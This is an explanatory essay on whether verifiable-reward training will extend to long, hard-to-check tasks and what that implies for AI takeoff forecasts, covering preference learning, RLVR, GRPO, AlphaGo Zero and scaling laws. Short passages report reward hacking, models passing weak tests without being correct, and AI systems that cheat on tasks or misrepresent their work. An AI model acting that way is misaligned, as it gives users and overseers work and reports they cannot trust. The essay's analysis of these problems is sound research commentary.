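# Whether current AI training methods will extend to harder tasks, and what that means for takeoff forecasts

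## Background: training methods, harder tasks and takeoff

AI developers now get many of their largest gains in mathematics and programming by having a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then reinforcing the attempts that succeed. But much of the work people do takes months, and experts may disagree at the end about whether it went well. It is unclear how far the same training will extend to such work, and the answer matters for forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

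A recent case from mathematics illustrates the question. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that an internal version of Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do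 this even though, according to the Fields medallist James Maynard, no human yet fully understood the proof.

Nothing comparable exists for running a research programme or a company. A program cannot certify within a day that a laboratory chose the right problems, and a founder cannot restart a firm a thousand times from the same point to see which strategy does best. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to synthetic data and to models that learn from whether their own attempts succeed. They consider how widely this approach generalizes to be the key question about whether data will limit AI progress.

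### How models learn

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the true continuation more likely. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true continuation. For example, if the model gives "1648" a probability of 0.9 after the words "The Thirty Years' War ended in", the penalty is about 0.1; if it gives 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. Training on trillions of words gives the model a great deal of knowledge and some ability to reason, because predicting text well often requires both. But pretraining rewards matching the text even when the text is wrong, so the model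 may well learn to continue a flawed proof with more errors.

Learning from human preferences supplies part of what is missing. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Since nobody can rank millions of answers by hand, developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs where no automatic check exists. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

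P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user asks for a letter of condolence, and the reward model gives a plain draft a score of 2 and a florid one a score of 1. The predicted chance that a reader prefers the plain draft is about 73%. During training, the language model writes many such letters, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are only an estimate of what people want, so enough training to raise them can lead to reward hacking, in which the model produces answers that score well for bad reasons, such as flattery or length.

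Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the estimate with an automatic check. It runs as a loop:

1. Developers choose a task, say a function that must sort customer records by date, and a set of tests for it.
2. The model writes many versions, perhaps sixty-four.
3. A program runs the tests on each version and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. If nine versions pass, the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the steps in those nine become more likely, and the loop continues with the next task.

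*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective in a form equivalent to maximizing

E[verify(y, y*)] − β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's attempt and y* is the reference answer. With a pass-or-fail check, the first term is the expected share of attempts that pass. The second term measures how far the model in training (π_θ) has drifted from a reference model (π_ref), and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. If all sixty-four versions fail, training has no success to reinforce. Pretraining therefore has to bring the model close enough to a solution that some attempts work, unless the developers find a sensible way to award partial credit.

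According to the same book, RLVR's key advantage is that it avoids reward-model error, and it can fail only when the model finds outputs that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests. That exception is broad, because a check measures only what its author thought to measure. *UI-Mate* (2026), a project that trains models to operate software through the screen, requires the check for every task to return 0 at the starting state and 1 at a reference finished state. Meeting this requirement shows only that the check agrees with the reference, so the project adds another stage to test whether the check captures the instruction.

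In practice, the two kinds of reward overlap. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) combines exact matching for answers with one correct form, test cases for code, and a preference model for search tasks. Even in mathematics, it uses a learned model to judge whether a freely worded answer is equivalent to the reference solution.

### Three questions that often run together

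Asking whether current methods will extend to harder tasks can mean asking whether RLVR works when developers apply it directly to those tasks. That depends largely on whether someone can build a suitable training environment. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how this might work in finance. A data company hires an expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts to design a simulated workplace with a data room, spreadsheets and criteria for success, and AI developers buy thousands of such environments. Direct training can fail because nobody can build a faithful simulation at an acceptable price, or because the criteria miss what a good buyout team does.

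A separate issue is transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks a model was not trained on. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes AI developers' bet that a model that has practised on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of environments, will acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. He regards whether this will happen as an open empirical question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more confident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei already sees plenty of generalization and thinks that AI could still do everything checkable without it. Mowshowitz mostly agrees, but adds that models tend to work less well outside the kinds of tasks they trained on.

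Small experiments suggest that transfer may be lopsided. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did, but gains on open-ended requests depended on using a reward model. The experiments used small models and single replies, so they did not test long projects.

Harder tasks may also require a different learning algorithm. People learn a job from a modest number of examples and keep learning as they do it, whereas today's models need far more practice and their weights do not normally change as they work. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if a humanlike learner were close, the effort to train models on checkable outcomes would be doomed. In his later essay, he reports the optimists' reply that inefficient training is a one-time cost spread over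 billions of uses. On this view, the important thing is how well a model learns within a single session, and more RLVR has been improving that.

These questions can have different answers, and evidence on one is easily mistaken for evidence on another. If a model gets better at financial spreadsheets after its developer buys a thousand spreadsheet environments, direct training has worked, but the result is not evidence of transfer. If direct training worked without transfer, progress would come one field at a time, as fast as people or AI systems could build environments. Even if a new algorithm is needed, models trained with current methods might help find it.

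### What makes a task hard to train on

Present abilities are a poor guide to which tasks will yield next. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points to a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, in which neither programming nor mathematics appeared at all. For tasks that AI cannot yet do, he recommends reasoning from their difficulty instead, including how much training data exists and how expensive it is to obtain a reward signal. In that spirit, five properties make a task hard to train on with current methods:

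- Length: one attempt takes weeks or months, so developers can afford few attempts, and the outcome reveals little about which early decision mattered.
- Unclear success: competent judges disagree about whether the work is good, or rely on standards that nobody has written down.
- Costly or slow feedback: the result depends on a laboratory experiment, a season's sales or a court's verdict.
- No replay: nobody can return to the same starting state and let the model try again many times in parallel.
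- Few examples: the world holds few past cases of the task, and each differs from the rest in ways that matter.

A task can be easy to check and still hard to train on. Patel's example is computer use, where progress has been slower than in coding even though a program can readily establish whether an online order went through. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but cannot send the same thousand through the checkout of a live shop, which would detect and block them. The remedy is to build replicas of common websites and applications, and this has so far taken a great deal of labour. (He also mentions other causes, among them the scarcity of good visual data in pretraining.)

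Length may matter less when the other conditions are favourable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 models will succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person years, provided that the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the forecast task length drops to hours or days. Running a company has all five difficult properties, so it is often contrasted with theorem proving.

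### Takeoff and research on AI itself

A takeoff forecast must estimate how long AI will take to go from human-level ability to far beyond it, and how broad the gains will be. Human-level ability here means doing a stated set of tasks as well as skilled people do. The term means little unless the tasks are stated. For example, Patel (2026) observes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but cannot be his video editor.

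Most forecasts of a short takeoff rest on the idea that AI could speed up AI research. Better systems would do more of the research, which would yield still better systems, and so on. Chan and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) gives the more colloquial names "fast takeoff" and "FOOM".

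The speed-up could plausibly begin in AI research because much of that research suits current training methods. Chan and colleagues note that it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place inside companies with unmatched data on their own workflows. For example, researchers can test a proposed improvement by checking whether it lowers the average prediction error on text held back from pretraining. Patel relies heavily on such measures, and he addresses Cindy Wu's objection that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a metric that a model cannot game. Her objection applies well to the part of research that involves deciding what to measure, but less to making a known training procedure more efficient.

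Takeoff forecasts depend partly on how well gains transfer between capabilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which affect economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so progress in algorithms could accelerate on its own while abilities useful in law, medicine or management lag behind. Whether those abilities catch up depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to them.

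In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel explains that by November 2026 he had come to expect AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His argument requires AI researchers, human or artificial, to find better learning algorithms that work in every field, but it doesn't require practice on proofs to make a model good at business. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, spread in a similar way, from translation to text and images generally. That the next improvements will be as general is a further assumption, and the breadth of a takeoff largely depends on it.

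### The state of play in late 2026

Developers continue to release stronger models every few weeks; Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon among the newest. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, but sometimes cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work or fail at debugging that experienced researchers can do. The most direct evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. METR's central estimate is that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributes most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). However,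 the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and METR cautions that they may overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

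## How fast AI has passed human level in single domains

Much of the case for expecting a short takeoff is based on a few tasks in which AI went from human level to far above it within months or even days. The board game Go became the standard example in 2017, and mathematics is the most prominent recent one.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at the board game Go. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating human experts' moves. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, started with only the rules and random play.

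Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. A single neural network takes a board position as input. It outputs a probability for every possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v), which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, favouring moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.
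2. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities (π), which are usually better than the network's own. The program picks its move from these.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, which gives a result (z) of 1 or −1.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (θ) to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games.

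Step 4 minimizes the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. The second penalizes the network for giving a low probability to moves that the search preferred, and the third discourages large weights, to prevent overfitting. As in RLVR, the final verdict is automatic, but here the search provides a target at every move as well. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right. As Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, point out, the quality of the games rises as the program improves, so it always has an opponent of its own strength.

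After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted expert moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

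Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero's opponents in chess and shogi were Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs that people had tuned by hand.

| Game | Training time needed to overtake an earlier champion program | Result of a 100-game match after full training |
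|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) |

These times are short partly because so many games were played in parallel. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to generate games, so one chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games from four hours of training. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days; a person playing five games a day would need almost 2,700 years to do the same. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the results are not evidence that skill at chess helps with shogi.

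### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky takes AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one could. He recalls that Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialized components from many companies, which would keep any single project from pulling far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero used none of the knowledge of Go that humans had built up over centuries, and it was stronger than its predecessors, with a simpler design. Yudkowsky also stresses that within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI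 redesigning itself.

He granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. But he argued that people had studied the same closed system and still took centuries to learn what the program learned in three days. In his view, anyone who still expected slow progress must assume that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast thinker cannot learn quickly. He wanted sceptics to write that assumption down and look for evidence against it.

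Hanson answered that the dispute was about abilities as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at narrow jobs, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines such tools in complicated ways, so he saw little reason to think that another tool would make the complexity unnecessary. After the original AlphaGo, he had similarly argued in Overcoming Bias' *How Different AGI Software* that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that big ones are rare. Examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view, as could evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

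Yudkowsky's inference requires that a compact learning method can produce broad ability and can quickly get the experience it needs. AlphaGo Zero is some evidence for the first condition but hardly any for the second, because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulator. A faster computer can therefore play more games in the same time, but it can't shorten a five-year drug trial. The centuries that people spent on Go show that people learn slowly from the experience they have, but not how much experience an efficient learner would need in medicine or business.

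Hanson's argument assumes that broad ability consists of many parts that no single method can supply. Language models have made this harder to believe, since one network that learned by predicting text can translate, draft contracts and write code. But these models start from the written record of human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. Their success therefore supports both Yudkowsky's view of simple architectures and Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge is valuable.

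### From beginner to best human

AlphaGo Zero's three days are also a poor measure of how long AI took to master Go, because they leave out the decades of research that came before. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has tried to measure how long AI takes to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. It covers chess in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020), Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), and a strategy video game in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020). It also covers two image recognition tasks, sorting photographs into categories in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) and detecting an eye disease in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson).

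| Task | Range crossed | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to better than any human | 1957–2006 | about 49 |
| Go | beginner to better than any human | before 1987–2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to high professional | from 1998 | about 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | just below expert to expert | 1996–2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet photographs | untrained person to trained person | 2012–2015 | 3 |

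Some of these dates depend on debatable choices. The chess figure ends in 2006, when a program's rating first passed that of every human player, rather than 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because one match does not establish who is stronger overall. The "untrained person" level for ImageNet is the median score of five people who tried the test. For diabetic retinopathy, Johnson says the crossing took about ten years, but the dates on the same page are twenty years apart.

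The chess data also suggest that programs kept improving at much the same pace as they passed the best humans. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75%. By AI Impacts' figures, the best program gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year, and then about 650 points by 2020, or 47 a year, though the 1957 rating comes from an unreliable source. Go programs improved much faster. By DeepMind's own ratings, its programs gained about 2,000 points in the two years from the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 to AlphaGo Zero. A much better method arrived just as Go programs were reaching the top of the human range, so the level itself does not seem to have caused the jump.

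Today's general models have moved through the range of human skill much faster than chess programs did. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which compares models with people on technical and scientific benchmarks, estimates that the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. It forecasts that they will match top performers by October 2027 (95% confidence interval May 2027 to March 2028), but warns that data on human performance are sparse.

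### Mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Mathematics shows how fast such a model can improve in a single subject. Patel recalls that in 2024 models could solve hardly any problems in a school mathematics competition, and that in 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students. His description of 2024 fits general language models, but two specialized Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the Olympiad that July, though people first had to translate the problems into formal language for them.

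Gains on research-level problems came even faster. FrontierMath is a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 contains its hardest problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. Some correct early answers may have been marked wrong, but the errors are unlikely to explain most of the rise, because a perfect model would still have scored 58% if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right.

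Unlike a benchmark problem, an open problem has no known answer. Earlier in 2026, models began to solve questions left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Patel notes that people could explain these successes away by saying that nobody might have seriously tried the problems, or that a similar solution might have already been in the literature. Neither explanation works for the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which is to determine whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026, and Patel treats the problem as solved by the AI in 88 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, will not make an award until at least two years after publication.

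In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 further manuscripts by the same model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many come with machine-checkable proofs in Lean, so people need only confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. OpenAI cautions that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so not all 722 should be counted as established theorems. Still, the checked ones show that models now produce new mathematics in quantity. So far, models have mostly proved or refuted given statements and have done little to build new theories.

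### What the fast cases have in common

Go and mathematics are very different activities, but they share two features that matter for training:

- A reliable check: the rules of Go determine the winner, and in mathematics a program can compare an answer with a known solution or verify a formal proof.
- Cheap repetition: both are replayable tasks, so a model can make millions of attempts from the same starting point, and a failed attempt costs only computing time.

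ImageNet, the other case where AI quickly passed human level, offered something similar. It was a large collection of photographs with agreed labels, and developers could train a network on it as many times as they liked.

These features are not enough for fast progress. Chess had both in 1957, and programs still took half a century to pass the best players. Developers also needed much more computing power, and for the jump in Go they needed a method that could learn from millions of games. Methods that use a reliable check now exist, so developers working on a new task with the same features need not wait decades for someone to invent them. This is a reason not to use the slow progress in chess as a guide to the future.

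It is harder to say whether the features are necessary, because the well-known cases are a biased sample. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, quotes the AI Impacts prompt that inspired it, which is about "intellectual skills where machines have surpassed humans". That wording excludes every task on which AI is still behind. Suppose that work on ten tasks began in 2012, and that five take three years to master and the other five take fifty. Someone who looked only at the mastered tasks in 2026 would see that each took three years, and might conclude that AI always moves quickly. Statisticians call this problem censoring, and the remedy is to include the unfinished cases. A list of old board games is also biased in the other direction, because it includes many years when computers were too slow.

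Benchmarks add a further bias because tests are easiest to build where answers are easy to mark. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently dating from the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks where correctness is harder to verify. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) similarly find that between 2023 and 2026, models passed expert baselines on a growing range of well-specified tasks with clear evaluations, while people kept decisive advantages in long-term reliability, solving novel problems and learning from few examples.

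The domains where AI has not yet passed human level include ordinary paid work and housework. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects as of April 2026. Housework shows the effect of easy repetition more clearly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), robots succeed at 89.4% of tasks on RLBench, a software simulation of handling objects, but at only 12% of real household tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much simulation contributes, but simulation does let a robot repeat a task a million times without having to replace anything it breaks.

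## What more compute buys: scaling laws for pretraining and reinforcement learning

The programs that quickly mastered Go and mathematics used a great deal of computing power, or compute, and developers expect to have much more of it. For pretraining, a simple formula forecasts the average prediction error fairly well. Forecasts for reinforcement learning are newer and cover fewer cases, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities.

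### The pretraining law

The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who called their main model Chinchilla. It estimates the loss L, which is the model's average penalty per token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

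*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, from a fit to more than 400 models. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that, because α and β are close, it is best to increase model size and the amount of training text at roughly the same rate. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight.

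With those values, the size term is 0.083 and the text term is 0.163. Suppose a developer gets ten times as much compute and makes both N and D about 3.16 times as large (the square root of ten). The terms fall to 0.056 and 0.118, so the loss drops by 0.072. The model then typically gives the true next token a probability about 7% higher, for example 0.32 instead of 0.30. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss by only 0.051 and requires ten times as much additional compute as the first.

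The formula is better for dividing a compute budget between model size and training text than for long-range forecasting. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap widens between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted.

### Why loss does not predict success on a hard task

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, we wouldn't know which tasks a model could do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most of the tokens in a proof are routine. Whether the proof works may depend on a few choices that barely affect the average. Because loss can be an imperfect proxy for performance, as *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes, Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their models on practical tasks.

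Success can also rise abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If a calculation has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in 37%. Someone who tracked only correct final answers would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid improvement.

Loss can still be informative when researchers know how it relates to scores on a given kind of task. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this relationship in chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, then trained them on examples of reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Lower pretraining loss went with higher scores after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation between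 0.93 and 0.99 depending on how much reinforcement learning the models had received. But the researchers fitted this relationship to puzzles of intermediate difficulty. They left the hardest of their five levels out of the overall scores because the models rarely solved any of its puzzles. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will first manage a task has a similar problem, because there are no successes yet to fit a curve to.

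### When human-written text runs short

The pretraining law assumes that developers can keep finding new text. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, and that developers would start training on roughly all of it between 2026 and 2032.

The formula can be used to roughly estimate the effect of a text shortage. If Chinchilla's developers had found no more text and put ten times the compute into a larger model, the loss would have dropped by 0.045 instead of 0.072. Increasing the model's size alone could not have lowered the loss by more than 0.083.

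Developers can stretch a limited supply of text by repeating it. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to about four times works nearly as well as training on new text, but further repetition soon loses its value. Developers also use synthetic text, including in mathematics and coding, where a program can filter out many of the mistakes. Without such a filter, synthetic text may add errors along with examples, so it is less clear that it can replace human writing.

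Reinforcement learning offers another way around the limited supply of text, because it needs problems and ways to check the answers instead. But it starts from a pretrained model, and its results depend heavily on that model's quality.

### How the RLVR update works

Developers commonly use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), or a variant of it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the main steps:

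1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often 16, and the automatic check gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is called the advantage. (Some versions also divide it by the standard deviation of the rewards.)
3. The algorithm makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A limit keeps any single update from changing the probabilities too much.

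If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If only one attempt passes, its advantage rises to 0.94, so the algorithm reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward is 0 and the average is 0 too. Every advantage is then 0 − 0 = 0, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when every attempt passes. A group is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure, which for a success rate of p has the probability

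1 − (1 − p)^16 − p^16

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that a group of 16 is useful | Attempts needed per useful group, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 15% | about 108 |
| 5% | 56% | about 29 |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 16 |
| 99% | 15% | about 108 |

A model therefore learns quickly from problems it sometimes solves and hardly at all from those it almost never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need new kinds of reasoning also provide no training signal.

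Larger groups of attempts help somewhat. With 256 attempts, a success rate of 0.1% gives a useful group 23% of the time, but each group takes 16 times as much compute as a group of 16. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem increases with the compute budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model, the data and the difficulty of the problems. Large groups are less practical for long tasks, because each attempt takes more compute but is still graded only once.

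### Curricula and partial credit

One remedy is a curriculum, which gives the model problems it can sometimes solve and moves on to harder ones as it improves. Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero a curriculum automatically, because its opponent was always as strong as it was. For other tasks, developers need a supply of problems at every level of difficulty. Khatri and colleagues used a simple version that permanently dropped any problem the model had solved in at least 90% of attempts. The model reached a higher score this way than when it trained on all the problems throughout.

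Developers can also help the model early in training and then withdraw the help. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) put solved examples before half the training problems at first, then steadily reduced that share to zero. The test used Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in pretraining data. A model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 5.0% of the test problems, and one trained with the temporary examples solved 26.3%, although neither saw any examples during the test.

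The Q experiment also shows the limits of partial credit. Both versions of training rewarded programs in proportion to the tests they passed, such as 0.4 for two tests out of five, with a bonus for passing all of them. This gave the model something to learn from, but with ordinary GRPO, much of what it learned was how to earn partial credit. It learned to write valid Q code 89% of the time and passed 27% of the individual tests, but it rarely solved a whole problem.

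According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), a reward for the outcome alone takes little compute but gives a weak training signal, while models that score the intermediate steps provide more information but use more compute.

Help given during training also does not always carry over to new problems. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on physics problems that it almost never solved, and tried five ways of supplying the physical setup, which is often the hardest part. The help changed what the model did during training, but Yang could not show that it improved results on new problems more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

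### How far more RL compute goes

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that results in mid-2023 first gave his team confidence that they could scale up the training of reasoning models (Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind*, describes the night they came in). Published measurements of how performance grows with RL compute took longer to appear. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on theirs, where a GPU-hour is one hour's use of a chip of the kind that trains AI models. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve:

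R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting score. A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. (A and B are unrelated to the constants in the pretraining law.) With B = 2, about the value the team measured for its own recipe, a model has made 90% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid. After that, more compute barely raises the score unless something else changes.

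In the largest test, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. This is good evidence that developers can forecast the returns to a given training recipe. But the researchers measured R on 1,000 held-out problems from the same mathematics collection as the training set, so the curve does not predict success on harder or different tasks.

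The ceiling also depends on the model, the data and the training recipe. Changing the numerical precision of the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger model passed the smaller one's final score using a sixth of the RL compute. A plateau in one training run is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general has stopped working.

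Later work found that the shape of the curve is hard to establish from a short training run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. Both fitted the first 200 training steps almost equally well. By step 350, a model trained on mathematics alone had stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code had levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

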